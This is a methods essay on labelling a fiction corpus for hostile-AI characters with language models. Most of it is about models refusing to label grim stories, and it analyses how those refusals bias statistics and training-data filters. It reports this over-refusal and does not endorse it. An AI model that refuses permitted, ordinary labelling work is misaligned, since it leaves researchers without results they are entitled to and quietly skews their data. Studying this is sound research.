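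Human readers also tend to blame AI villains less than human ones. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), people read a story in which a user tells an AI to make money and the AI decides to hack bank accounts. Readers rated the AI's blame at 74 out of 100. When the roles were reversed and a human chose to hack the accounts, the human's blame was 94. With an explicit order to hack, the ratings were 47 for the AI and 87 for the human. A model that judges an AI villain more gently may therefore only be reproducing this human tendency. Changing the villain from a computer to an officer can also change the motive, because the computer would be switched off if replaced, while the officer would only lose a job.

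At least three people should label each passage without seeing any model's answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) is a good precedent. Two of its authors judged 200 model responses as safe or unsafe without knowing which model had written each one, how that model had been trained or what any automated judge had said. Each reader should also see only one version of a story, because someone who reads both the plain and the gory versions will guess the purpose. If readers' labels differ between the two versions, the passages aren't properly matched, or people react to gore too.

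If the copy trained with safety examples refuses to label the grimmest stories, its remaining labels come from an easier set. The researcher should therefore compare labels only on stories that both copies labeled.

### Bias or poor reading

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* uses signal detection theory to separate how well a model tells unsafe requests from safe ones from how readily it refuses. The same formulas work for labels. If *H* is the share of hostile stories that a model catches and *F* is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then

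*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d′* means that the model separates the two kinds of story better. A higher *c* means that it is more reluctant to say "hostile". The table shows four invented labellers.

| Labeller | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
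| Unbiased | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Softens | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Overstates | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Reads poorly | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |

The labeller that softens and the one that reads poorly miss the same number of hostile stories and differ only in their false alarms. In the refusal study, system prompts mostly changed *c* and had smaller, less consistent effects on *d′*. Safety training might affect labels in the same way, but it could also make a model soften some stories and overstate others. *H* would then fall while *F* rose, as happens when a model reads poorly. To tell the two apart, the researcher would have to calculate *d′* separately for the plain and gory versions. If it fell only on the gory ones, and only in the copy with safety examples, generally poor reading would be an unlikely explanation.

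## What refusals and shifted labels do to corpus statistics and filters

A labeller's refusals and wrong labels affect the corpus totals, whatever their cause. An invented corpus of 10,000 stories, with assumed numbers throughout, shows how far off those totals can be. The hostile-AI label is correct for 4,000 of the stories, or 40%. The labeller refuses 44% of these stories and 2% of the others. The 44% is the rate from Zhu and colleagues' interviews with gun violence survivors, which is probably much too high for ordinary fiction. When the labeller answers, it correctly labels 80% of the hostile-AI stories (its *sensitivity*) and correctly leaves 95% of the others unlabelled (its *specificity*).

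| | Hostile AI | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Refused | 1,760 | 120 | 1,880 |
| Answered | 2,240 | 5,880 | 8,120 |
| Answered and labelled hostile | 1,792 | 294 | 2,086 |

### Dropping the refusals

The simplest way to handle refusals is to leave them out and report the share of hostile-AI stories among the rest. Let *p* be the true share, *a* the refusal rate for hostile-AI stories and *b* the refusal rate for the others. Even if every label the model gives is correct, the researcher will measure

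share among answered stories = *p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)]

Here that is 0.224 / 0.812, or 27.6% instead of 40%.

The measured odds equal the true odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiplied by (1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*), so the bias depends on how unequal the two refusal rates are. A labeller that refused 44% of stories regardless of category would waste a lot of money, but the measured share would still be 40%. With refusal rates of 5% and 0.5%, which are more plausible for a recent model, the measured share would be 38.9%, an error most researchers could accept. The proportional error is larger for rare categories. If only 5% of the stories showed a hostile AI, the original refusal rates would cut the measured share to 2.9%.

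Labelling errors can distort comparisons even when the exact shares don't matter. Suppose hostile AIs appear in 40% of old magazine stories and 40% of recent web fiction, but the web fiction is gorier. If the labeller refuses 10% of the hostile magazine stories, 44% of the hostile web stories and 2% of everything else, the measured shares among the remaining stories are 38.0% and 27.6%. The researcher would wrongly report that fiction about AI has become friendlier. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) states that a regression on model labels gives unbiased estimates only if the labelling errors average zero within every group compared. Since each model makes different errors, a trend could also disappear when someone repeats the study with another model.

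A similar distortion has occurred in real data. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, had language models infer race from the names of 19,998 North Carolina voters who had stated their own race. A quarter of the voters were Black, but Claude Haiku 4.5's labels implied a share of 9.7%. Haiku gave no usable label for 75% of the Black voters, compared with 18% of the Hispanic voters. Wrong labels added to the shortfall. A model might be cautious about guessing race from a name for different reasons than about labelling a story, but uneven gaps in the labels would skew the statistics in the same way.

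### Labels missing not at random

Statisticians call data *missing not at random* when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. The refused labels fit this definition because a story whose correct label is "hostile AI" is 22 times as likely to lack a label as any other story.

A larger corpus wouldn't correct the estimate. With 8,120 answered stories, the usual 95% margin of error around 27.6% is about one point. With ten million stories in the corpus, the margin would shrink to a few hundredths of a point, but the estimate would still be 12 points too low. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, uses missing data as an example of a problem that only better data can reduce. He also argues that researchers too readily assume that data are missing at random, because the assumption lets them report a single number.

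A more careful researcher might use the answered stories at each level of violence to represent the refused ones at that level, giving the violent stories more weight. This works only if refusals depend solely on something a program can measure, such as the number of violent words. But the model may refuse a story about a murderous computer more or less often than an equally bloody story about a loyal robot.

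Pipal and colleagues found a bias that this kind of weighting doesn't fix. White voters in their sample were 4.3 years older than Black voters on average, and Haiku's labels overstated that gap by 6.0 years. Of those 6.0 years, 4.4 came from which voters received labels. Haiku tended to answer "Unknown" for older Black voters, so giving the labelled Black voters more weight would not have corrected their average age. These "Unknown" answers added more bias than the outright refusals, but the study doesn't establish whether they came from safety training or uncertainty. A story labeller that picks "none of the above" to avoid a subject could cause the same kind of bias without ever refusing.

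### Bounds that need no assumption about refusals

A researcher who knows nothing about the refused stories can still calculate the lowest and highest possible share of stories that show a hostile AI. If none of the 1,880 refused stories shows one, the share is 2,240 / 10,000, or 22.4%. If all of them do, it is 4,120 / 10,000, or 41.2%. Both figures assume for now that the answered stories are labeled correctly. The true share, 40%, is near the top of the range because most of the refused stories show a hostile AI.

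The width of the range is always the share of stories refused, here 18.8 points. Worst-case bounds are often criticized for being this wide. Manski recounts that the statistician Cochran helped to propose a worst-case analysis of survey non-response in 1954, but later decided that its error values were too large to be useful. For a labelling run, though, the width depends on the model. With the milder refusal rates of 5% and 0.5%, the bounds are 38.0% and 40.3%, and few people would need a more sophisticated method.

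Weak assumptions can narrow a wide range. It seems safe to assume that refused stories are at least as likely to show a hostile AI as answered ones, which raises the lower bound from 22.4% to 27.6%. Separating the reasons for missing labels also helps. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) showed this with HIV tests in Malawi, some of which were missing only because of careless data collection. Suppose that dropped connections also cause the labelling run to lose 1,000 stories at random. The range is 26.9 points wide if the researcher treats them like refusals, but stays 18.8 points wide if the researcher sets them aside as random losses. However, long novels may time out more often than short stories, in which case the losses aren't random.

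A second source of information about the refused stories could narrow the range further. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) used language models' readings of customer-service conversations to bound the average of partly missing ratings, which made the intervals about 89% narrower. The extra measurement can be inaccurate, but once the true rating is known, it must not help predict whether the rating is missing. A count of violent words would probably fail this condition because, among hostile-AI stories, models are more likely to refuse the bloodier ones.

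### Correcting the wrong labels

The bounds so far assume perfect labels. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the labeller marks 2,086 of the 8,120 answered stories as hostile, so the measured share falls to 25.7%. Bounds computed from these labels run from 20.9% to 39.7% and no longer contain the true share.

The standard repair is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, a formula from 1978 that epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It solves the equation for the measured share, given earlier for Zephyr's hate-speech labels, for the true share:

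corrected share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the answered stories this gives (0.257 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75, or 27.6%. That is the correct share among the answered stories, but it is 12 points too low for the whole corpus because the formula doesn't account for the unanswered ones. In simulations, *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found the method generally unbiased when the people tested were a fair sample of the population. Even then, it overestimated when the true share was 5% or less and specificity was 95% or lower, mainly because it rounds negative estimates up to zero. It could therefore also overestimate the share of hostile AIs in a corpus where they are rare.

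A researcher gets the sensitivity and specificity by comparing the model's labels with hand labels on some of the stories. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that these figures can be reused for other corpora if the labeller's errors depend only on the true label. That is doubtful for dark fiction, since a labeller may soften its label for a gory killing more often than for a bloodless one. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used shared error rates to compare two models' accuracy on biology questions, and the corrected estimate ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. This problem gets worse as the denominator of the formula shrinks, so the correction is unreliable for a labeller only slightly better than chance.

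The correction formula cannot work when a labeller flags no cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge that flagged no problems in one batch of conversations, which left the formula with nothing to rescale. A story researcher would have the same problem with a labeller that recorded every murder as "conflict".

### Reading a sample of the refusals

People can recover the missing information by reading the refused stories. Survey statisticians have used this idea since 1946, when Hansen and Hurwitz proposed sending interviewers to a random sample of the people who hadn't returned a postal questionnaire. Neusy, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Non-response follow-up for business surveys*, explain that an estimate combining the original and follow-up responses is unbiased if everyone in the follow-up sample responds, but that this is no longer realistic for businesses. A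 complete follow-up is much more realistic for stories, because it only requires readers willing to finish grim ones.

Suppose a researcher draws 200 of the 1,880 refused stories at random, reads them, and finds a hostile AI in 187, or 93.5%. The overall share is then the average of the two groups, weighted by size:

0.812 × 27.6% + 0.188 × 93.5% = 40.0%

Uncertainty about the refused stories adds only about 0.6 points either way to this estimate. Reading 50 of them would add 1.3 points, so correcting for the refusals takes little work.

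Neusy and colleagues advise closing the first round of collection before drawing the follow-up sample. A labelling project should likewise finish its retries before sampling refusals, or some of the sampled "refusals" will turn into answers. Checking the replies before reading any stories also helps. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), human annotators checked 500 replies that a model judge had classed as refusals and found a real answer in 27% of them.

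The hand labels can also replace the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Design-based supervised learning*, which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced, gives each story a corrected value:

corrected value = *g* + (*R* / π)(*Y* − *g*)

Here *g* is a guess based on the model's output, *R* is 1 if a person labelled the story and 0 otherwise, *Y* is the person's label, and π is the story's chance of being chosen for hand labelling. The formula uses the guess unchanged for stories that nobody labelled. For the others, it corrects any mistake in the guess and gives that correction enough weight to represent the unlabelled stories too.

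In the invented corpus, the guess is the model's label for an answered story and zero for a refusal. Each of the 187 hostile stories found among the refusals counts 9.4 times, which makes 1,758. The researcher also reads 200 random answered stories and finds 11 hostile AIs that the labeller missed and 7 false alarms. The difference of 4 counts 40.6 times, which adds 162 to the 2,086 stories labelled hostile. The total is 4,006 stories, or 40.1%, with a margin of about 3.5 points. The guess for the refusals was badly wrong, but according to *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), the method only requires that the researcher know each item's chance of selection and that no chance be close to zero. Reading only the short refused stories would break that rule.

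If the researcher had read 400 stories chosen at random from the whole corpus, without using the language model, the margin would have been 4.8 points. The model's labels on thousands of stories therefore help as much as reading roughly 370 more stories by hand. The saving is real but modest, and someone who only wants a single percentage might reasonably skip the model. A model is more useful when the project needs a label on every story, or many comparisons between authors and decades.

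All of this assumes the readers' labels are correct, but careful readers disagree about stories. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) extends the method to imperfect readers. Experts decide the correct label for a random part of the hand-labelled sample. The method uses the experts' labels to correct for errors in the ordinary readers' labels, then uses the readers' labels to correct for errors in the model's.

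### Good scores on an easier set

On the stories it answered, the labeller agrees with people 90.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Most papers would report these agreement figures and few reviewers would object to them, but the share of hostile-AI stories calculated from the same labels is 25.7%.

If refusals count as failures, accuracy falls to 73.8% and the F1 score for the hostile-AI label falls from 0.83 to 0.59. Pipal and colleagues saw a larger drop on real data. Haiku's F1 score for Black voters was 0.79 among those it labelled, but 0.29 when the unlabelled ones counted as missed.

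Refusing can also improve a labeller's score, because a labeller that skips difficult stories is scored only on the easy ones. Haiku was correct on 89.3% of the voters it labelled, while pyethnicity, an older tool trained on voter records, was correct on 78.5% of all the voters. On the voters that both had labelled, pyethnicity was slightly more accurate, at 90.0%. When Pipal and colleagues let it skip as many voters as Haiku had, its accuracy rose to 94.1%. Anyone choosing between two story labellers should therefore compare them on the same stories and report the share of stories each one labelled alongside its accuracy.

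Even with no refusals, a model's labels can agree well with human labels and still give the wrong total. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), which uses language models to find bias against homeless people, reports the gap between the model's and the human labellers' prevalence estimates because that gap may not show up in F1 and kappa.

Results should also report refusals separately. *Refusal Is Not Scored* tested bias-detection tools on answers about Americans and North Koreans. In one dataset, one model, Llama 3.1 8B, had refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. A word-list tool scored the refusals as clean, so including them made the answers about North Koreans look less biased. A program that records refused stories as "none of the above" would similarly undercount the most violent AIs in fiction. The paper recommends publishing refusal rates for each group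 separately, which for fiction could mean each genre, decade or level of violence.

### Keep or remove

Researchers can report a statistic with a margin of error, but a filter that removes hostile-AI stories from a model's training text must either keep or remove each story that the labeling model refused to label.

| Refusals count as | Hostile-AI stories removed | Other stories removed | Hostile share of what remains |
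|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 44.8% | 4.9% | 27.9% |
| Remove | 88.8% | 6.9% | 7.4% |

A program that deletes stories labelled "hostile AI" will by default keep the stories the labeller refused to label, since they don't carry that label. It therefore misses more than half of the hostile-AI stories it should delete. About 80% of those it misses are refused stories, which are probably the most graphic in the corpus.

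Removing the refused stories looks much better here, because it deletes 1,760 more hostile-AI stories and only 120 others. A refusal is better evidence of a hostile AI than the label is, since 94% of the refused stories show one, compared with 86% of the stories labelled hostile. But this depends on hostile AIs being common. If they appeared in only 1% of the 10,000 stories, the refused stories would include 44 with a hostile AI and 198 without.

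The harmless stories that a cautious labeller refuses are likely to be grim ones, such as the one about the loyal robot. If stories about AIs behaving well under pressure are good training material, as the experiments with synthetic documents suggest, removing every refused story discards some of the best examples.

How to handle refusals therefore depends on what the filter is for. A developer who has plenty of text and wants as few hostile AIs in it as possible should remove the texts the model refused to label. Someone assembling a collection of stories about admirable AIs should have a person read the refused texts, and a researcher who wants examples of hostile AIs should look there first. An experiment on whether hostile-AI stories make models misbehave should not keep the refused texts by default, because a training set that still contains 55% of those stories is a poor test of what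 happens without them. Tice and colleagues avoided this problem by filtering with a keyword blocklist, which produces no refusals.

A better filter does not guarantee a better model. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, used language models to remove suspect examples from 1,000 ordinary chat conversations before fine-tuning four models on the rest. Their best filter did as well as or better than the alternatives on multiple-choice tests of misalignment, but its advantage in open-ended conversations was unclear. The results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of examples at random. The datasets were small and contained chat rather than fiction, but any test of a story filter should also include a comparison with random deletion of equal size.

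### Classifiers trained on the labels

A small classifier trained on a large model's labels, like the ones Johnson and colleagues ran on the Dolma corpus, gives every story a label, including the kinds the large model refused to label, so the refusal rate in the final dataset is zero.

What the small classifier learns depends on how the project treated the large model's refusals. If the project dropped them, the training set lacks 44% of the hostile-AI stories, probably the most violent ones, and the classifier has to generalize to such stories from milder examples. It may do this well, since a computer's lie about a radio is much the same whether or not the next scene is bloody. If the project recorded refusals as "not hostile", then 28% of the stories with that label are mislabeled, and the classifier may learn that extreme violence by a machine is a sign of a harmless story. If it recorded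 them as "hostile", the classifier may learn to treat gore as hostility and label the loyal robot hostile.

The limited evidence suggests that missing examples are especially harmful. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) found that removing correct examples from a category reduced the accuracy of user-intent classifiers faster than adding wrong ones. The researchers also replaced a growing share of the training labels with "unknown", and past a certain point the classifier predicted nothing else. A project that records its refusals as "none of the above" risks a milder version of the same failure.

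Errors in the teacher's labels also weaken filters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) flipped training labels at random and found that filtering became substantially worse. Classifiers that labelled individual tokens still worked well when trained on low-quality labels, but classifiers that labelled whole documents did not. A hostile-AI label applies to a whole story, so it needs the less robust kind of classifier. Random flips may also understate the damage, because they are spread across all sorts of documents, whereas a cautious labeller's mistakes would be concentrated in the violent ones.

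A researcher who has already read 200 refused stories has a good test set for the small classifier. If the classifier flags most of the 187 that contain a hostile AI and none of the other 13, it can label the kind of story its teacher model refused. A high score on stories the teacher answered can't show this.

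## Rewording the task and constraining the answer

Researchers can correct the totals after a run by reading a sample by hand, but a better prompt might prevent some of the refusals and wrong labels. Without changing the model, they can change what the prompt says about the task, how it defines the labels, how much of the story it includes and which answers it allows.

### Saying what the labels are for

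A model may refuse to label a story because it mistakes the task for a request for harmful help. A sentence explaining the task might prevent this. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) had a model judge whether chatbot replies gave usable help with harmful requests, and the prompt included the words "You are only classifying existing text". A prompt for labelling stories could include the same sentence, but the paper didn't test its prompt without it, so the results don't show whether it helps.

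Giving the model a professional role did not prevent refusals in the interviews with gun violence survivors. Most of the prompts behind the 44% refusal rate cast the model as an anthropologist. The role may have helped a little, but Zhu and colleagues don't compare refusals with and without it. *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (2025) tested replies to hate speech. One model's refusals fell from 0.9% to 0.1% or less when the prompt gave it the role of a charity worker, but it rarely refused even without the role.

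Claiming permission may make refusals more likely. In the cyber-defence competition, models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team", and 11.6% of the others. Among requests that also contained attack terms such as "exploit", they refused 50.0% of those that mentioned authorisation and 28.7% of those that didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may associate such claims with attempts to trick them. The evidence is thin, because the published percentages imply that only about ten requests had both an attack term and a claim of authorisation, and students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when a request looked suspicious.

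Campbell and colleagues also rewrote requests to remove the claims, and refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence, but the rewrites also changed other words. In their published example, "to train our cyber athletes" became "to enhance our skills", which still states a purpose.

Asking a model to answer as a particular kind of person can also increase refusals. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 open models by asking how people of various races, religions, genders and disabilities would label a text. When the task was to label offensiveness, adding the person to the prompt raised Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate from almost zero to 13.2%, and Llama 3 8B's from about 9% to 23.5%. This is only weak evidence against using professional roles, because there may be good reasons for a model not to speak for "a Black person" that don't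 apply to speaking as a literary scholar.

The safest wording is probably a short, true description of the material and the job, such as "The text below is a published short story. Choose the labels that describe it." It shouldn't mention that the project is looking for dangerous AIs, because the model may then find more of them. Zhu and colleagues left their study plan out of the prompts for a similar reason: they didn't want the models to take themes from the plan instead of the interviews.

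### Defining "hostile AI"

A definition that excludes violence the AI didn't cause should reduce overstated labels. This works only if the model applies the definition, and it may default to a different meaning of the label. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) gives the example of "you are awful at this", which may count as toxic in an online game but not as hate speech under a definition that requires an attack on a protected group.

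The same researchers at the California Institute of Technology tested this in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026). They had nine models label comments from five collections, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive text. They also asked each model to explain toxicity in its own words, and measured how close the explanation came to each collection's definition. Models whose explanations were closer tended to label more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between the collections.

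Giving the models the official definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. Across all the improved prompts, which included definitions, worked examples and automatic prompt tuning, the models corrected 34.8% of their original mistakes, but only 20.8% of those they had made with more than 90% confidence. If about 20 labels in 100 are wrong and a new prompt fixes seven of them, yet accuracy rises by only two points, the prompt must also change about five correct labels to wrong ones.

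The definition did affect the models' labels, however. When Casanova and colleagues supplied a narrow definition from another collection, which required an attack on someone's identity, the share of comments labelled positive fell by 7 to 12 points. The broadest definitions raised it by 9 to 13 points. Average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% throughout, so it could not be used to detect a definition that was wrong for the task. A careless definition of hostile AI could therefore shift the results for a whole corpus without noticeably lowering the models' average confidence.

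Safety training may have contributed to the persistent mistakes, but all nine models had received instruction training, and Casanova and colleagues say they can't separate safety constraints from limits of ability. The models are also older, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3.

Guan and colleagues gained much more from precise wording. Their judge agreed with a human reviewer on 90.5% of 624 replies under an older set of instructions and on 98.6% under the final version. Under the final instructions, repeating a harmful goal doesn't count as helping with it, and the judge should ignore the intent behind the user's request. One of the researchers supplied the human verdicts, so the score measures how well the model applied their own standard, which is what a labelling project needs to know. The toxicity labels, by contrast, came from many annotators who may have applied the official definitions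 loosely.

The hostile-AI label needs a similar separation between the AI's conduct and everything around it. A draft could read:

> Answer "yes" if an AI character deliberately acts, or tries to act, against the people it is supposed to serve. These are the people it was built or assigned to work for or protect, whether or not they deserve its loyalty. Judge only what the AI does and why. Ignore violence by other characters, harm that the AI tries to prevent, and the narrator's approval or disapproval. Answer "no" if the AI only considers a hostile act, causes harm by accident, or lies to or fights outsiders to protect the people it serves. Answer "unclear" if the text doesn't show who caused the harm or whether the AI meant it.

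Under this definition, the ore carrier's computer gets "yes" and the robot that hides the children gets "no". If the captain never learns whether the computer or a faulty valve cut off the air, the answer is "unclear". The prison ship's computer gets "yes" for killing the torturers, because it was installed to serve them. A researcher could reasonably decide the other way, but the definition has to cover the case or each model will label it differently.

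The draft also gives the answer "no" for a military AI that massacres foreign civilians on its owners' orders, because the AI is serving the people it was built for. Researchers who want to identify such stories need a second label for any AI that deliberately harms people.

Before the full run, the researcher should ask the model to explain "hostile AI" in its own words and check where its explanation differs from the definition. Casanova and colleagues also recommend trying several plausible definitions and reporting how much the results change. If two reasonable wordings give shares of 12% and 19% on the same stories, reporting only one figure would be misleading.

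### How much of the story to send

Labelling from the original text avoids the softening and omissions that a summary can introduce. It costs more, and showing the model the gruesome details may increase refusals. It is usually still worth doing, because a refusal is visible, unlike a killing that a summary leaves out.

Very short extracts are also hard to label. Casanova and colleagues found that the models' least confident mistakes were mostly on fragments, with a median length of six words, and that better prompts rarely fixed them. Many were single words from game chats, such as "noob" or "bot", whose meaning depended on the missing conversation. The last sentence of the massacre scene, with the robot's arms "red to the elbow", likewise depends on the text before it.

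But sending more text isn't always better. Zhu and colleagues gave their smaller model the same interviews both whole and in short pieces. With whole interviews, the share of the model's themes that matched something the human coders had noted was 11 or 12 percentage points higher. But the share of the coders' main themes that it found was about 32 points lower than when each piece paired a question with its answer. A current model would probably handle an hour-long interview better. Zhu and colleagues don't say whether the refusal rate depended on length.

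A short story can normally go to the model whole. A novel may have to go in chapters, along with a list of the characters and a summary of the plot so far. Labeling the novel hostile if any chapter gets a "yes" lets false alarms accumulate. If each of 30 chapters has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a harmless novel has a 26% chance of being flagged. A final request that combines the evidence from the flagged chapters should remove some of these mistakes. It can also take account of a last chapter that reveals who really cut off the air.

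### A fixed list of answers

Many labelling prompts tell the model to answer only with a label, which seems to reduce refusals in some models. When Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues left the form of the answer open, Gemma 2 9B refused 39.7% of requests to label offensiveness. It refused 13.2% on average across all the prompts, a third of which left the form open, so it must have refused almost none of the requests for a bare label. By the same arithmetic, Llama 2 13B refused about 94% of requests for a bare label, up from 74.3% when the form was open. The choice of model and task affected refusals more than the wording did.

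A program can also enforce the list. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and *constrained decoding* sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero. It then scales up the rest so that they add to one:

new probability = old probability / total probability of the allowed answers

Suppose a model has read the story of the ship's computer and has a 70% chance of starting a refusal. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each label is a single token.

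| Next token | Free answer | Only labels allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a refusal | 70% | 0% |
| "conflict" | 18% | 60% |
| "hostile" | 12% | 40% |

The probabilities of the allowed answers total 30%, so the program divides each by 0.3. The refusal disappears and the story gets a label, but the most likely label is wrong.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that a constraint like this can't make the right answer less likely if the right answer is on the list and the prompt stays the same. In the example, the chance of "hostile" rises from 12% to 40%. The proof treats a refusal and a wrong answer as equally bad, which makes sense for the mathematics problems and letter puzzles in their experiments. For stories, a wrong label is worse, because a refused story can still go to another reader, while one wrongly labelled "conflict" goes unnoticed among thousands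 of others.

In the invented corpus of 10,000 stories, the labeller refused to label 1,760 of those with a hostile AI. If all of them had the probabilities in the table, randomly sampling labels with those probabilities would label 1,056 of them "conflict". A program that always took the more likely label would label all 1,760 "conflict" and report no refusals. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) labels hate speech by taking the more likely of "Yes" and "No", so its method can't reveal whether a model would have refused.

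Enforcing the list may bring little benefit with a capable model anyway. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) compared free and constrained answers on five ordinary classification tasks. For Gemma 4 31B, the constraint changed whether the answer was correct on fewer than 0.1% of the texts in each task. On some tasks, the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, did worse with the constraint. A researcher can therefore name the permitted labels in the prompt, let the model answer freely, and have the program reject any answer not on the list.

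The list should include "declined", for a model that won't label a story because of its content. This differs from "none of the above", which describes the story, and "unclear", which describes the evidence in the text. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) similarly requires answers to multiple-choice questions to be "one of the given labels or ABSTAIN". An explicit code is also easier to count than an apology. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but that the rate was 4% or less by early 2026.

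Adding "declined" to an enforced list doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. In the example, the program takes the 70% probability of the opening words of a refusal and divides it among the allowed labels in proportion to the probability they already had. If "declined" had a probability near zero, it stays near zero, so the prompt has to explain the option.

A model may underuse an option even when the prompt explains it. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) gave small Qwen models (up to 4 billion parameters) lists of ten tools, none of which suited the request, and told them to answer "None" in such cases. Compared with free answers, restricting the models to a fixed list that included "None" clearly reduced correct uses of "None" in four of six tests, by as much as 29.5 points, and did not clearly increase them in any. Because "None" meant that no tool fitted, the result applies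 more directly to "none of the above" than to "declined". A model may also overuse such an option by choosing it whenever a story is difficult.

Commercial services report some refusals separately. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* explains that a model can still refuse when the developer has fixed the format of its answers, and that the refusal arrives in its own field. Anthropic's developer documentation warns that a refusal arrives as a successful response with "refusal" as the stop reason, so a program that checks only for errors will miss it. The response also identifies the policy category behind the refusal, which is worth saving because it may show which kinds of story the model avoids.

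### Sending refused stories to a second reader

Once the program can identify the refused stories, it can send them to another model or to a person. Dropping them, as in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, would bias the statistics for a story corpus. Sending them back to the same model mostly wastes money. Anthropic says that this usually produces another refusal and advises developers to try a different model.

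When a second model labels the stories the first refuses, the grimmest stories get their labels from a different model. If the second model applies the label "hostile" more readily than the first, violent genres will look more hostile partly because it labelled more of their stories. The program should therefore record which model labelled each story. Anthropic offers a convenient automatic switch to another model after a refusal, but without that record it would mix the two models' labels.

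If the second model also labels a few hundred stories that the first one labeled, comparing their labels will show how far the two differ. Those stories are milder than the refused ones, so a person should also check some of the second model's labels on refused stories.

Stories that the second model also refuses should go to a person. In the invented corpus, if the second model labels 1,700 of the 1,880 refused stories, 180 remain. People can label that many, but they will be reading the most disturbing stories in the collection one after another. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that reading traumatic accounts is an emotional burden, even though their human coders completed every interview. It would be considerate to divide the stories among several readers and mix in some milder ones. The milder stories would also make it harder for readers to guess that a story is there because a model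 refused it.

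## Base models, permissive models and purpose-trained classifiers

If a safety-trained chat model refuses to label some stories, another such model may refuse many of the same ones. Researchers could instead label them with a base model, a *permissive model* (one that follows instructions but rarely refuses), a classifier trained for the task, or a list of keywords. Any of these could also label the whole corpus if accurate enough.

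### Reading a label from a base model

A base model only continues text, so the researcher has to write a document in which the label is the natural next word. The document starts with a few short stories, each followed by "Hostile AI: yes" or "Hostile AI: no". The story to be labelled comes last, followed only by "Hostile AI:". The researcher then looks up the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the next word.

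If every "yes" example is bloody and every "no" example is peaceful, the model may continue the wrong pattern. So at least one "no" example should be as grim as the story of the loyal robot at the massacre.

Suppose that after the story of the ship's computer, the model gives "yes" a probability of 24% and "no" 36%. The other 40% is spread over words that aren't labels. Dividing each label's probability by their total, 60%, gives 40% for "yes" and 60% for "no", so the program records "no", which is wrong.

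The model may favour "no" whatever the story says, perhaps because the last example was a "no". *Contextual calibration* measures this preference by putting a meaningless placeholder such as "N/A" where the story would go. The program then divides the odds of "yes" for the story by the odds for the placeholder:

corrected odds = (yes / no for the story) / (yes / no for the placeholder)

| Text in the last position | "yes" | "no" | Share for "yes" | Corrected share |
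|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's computer | 24% | 36% | 40% | 73% |
| Loyal robot | 6% | 54% | 10% | 31% |
| "N/A" | 10% | 40% | 20% | 50% |

The odds are 24/36, or 0.67, for the ship's computer and 10/40, or 0.25, for the placeholder. Dividing the first by the second gives 2.67, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. The loyal robot's probability stays below 50%, so both labels are now right.

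The correction is less reliable on real tasks. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) tested it on nine datasets with eight examples in the prompt. For one model, the correction raised accuracy from 54% to 67% on sorting questions by type and from 73% to 84% on sorting news articles. On hate speech, accuracy fell from 61.33% to 38.67%. The two figures add up to 100%, and neither varied across five runs, so the model probably gave every text one label before the correction and the other label after. Average accuracy over the nine datasets fell by almost two points.

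A researcher who has some hand-labelled stories can skip the placeholder and choose the cut-off that works best on them. In the table, any cut-off between 10% and 40% on the uncorrected share would separate the two stories. The researcher can't test the cut-off on the same stories used to choose it.

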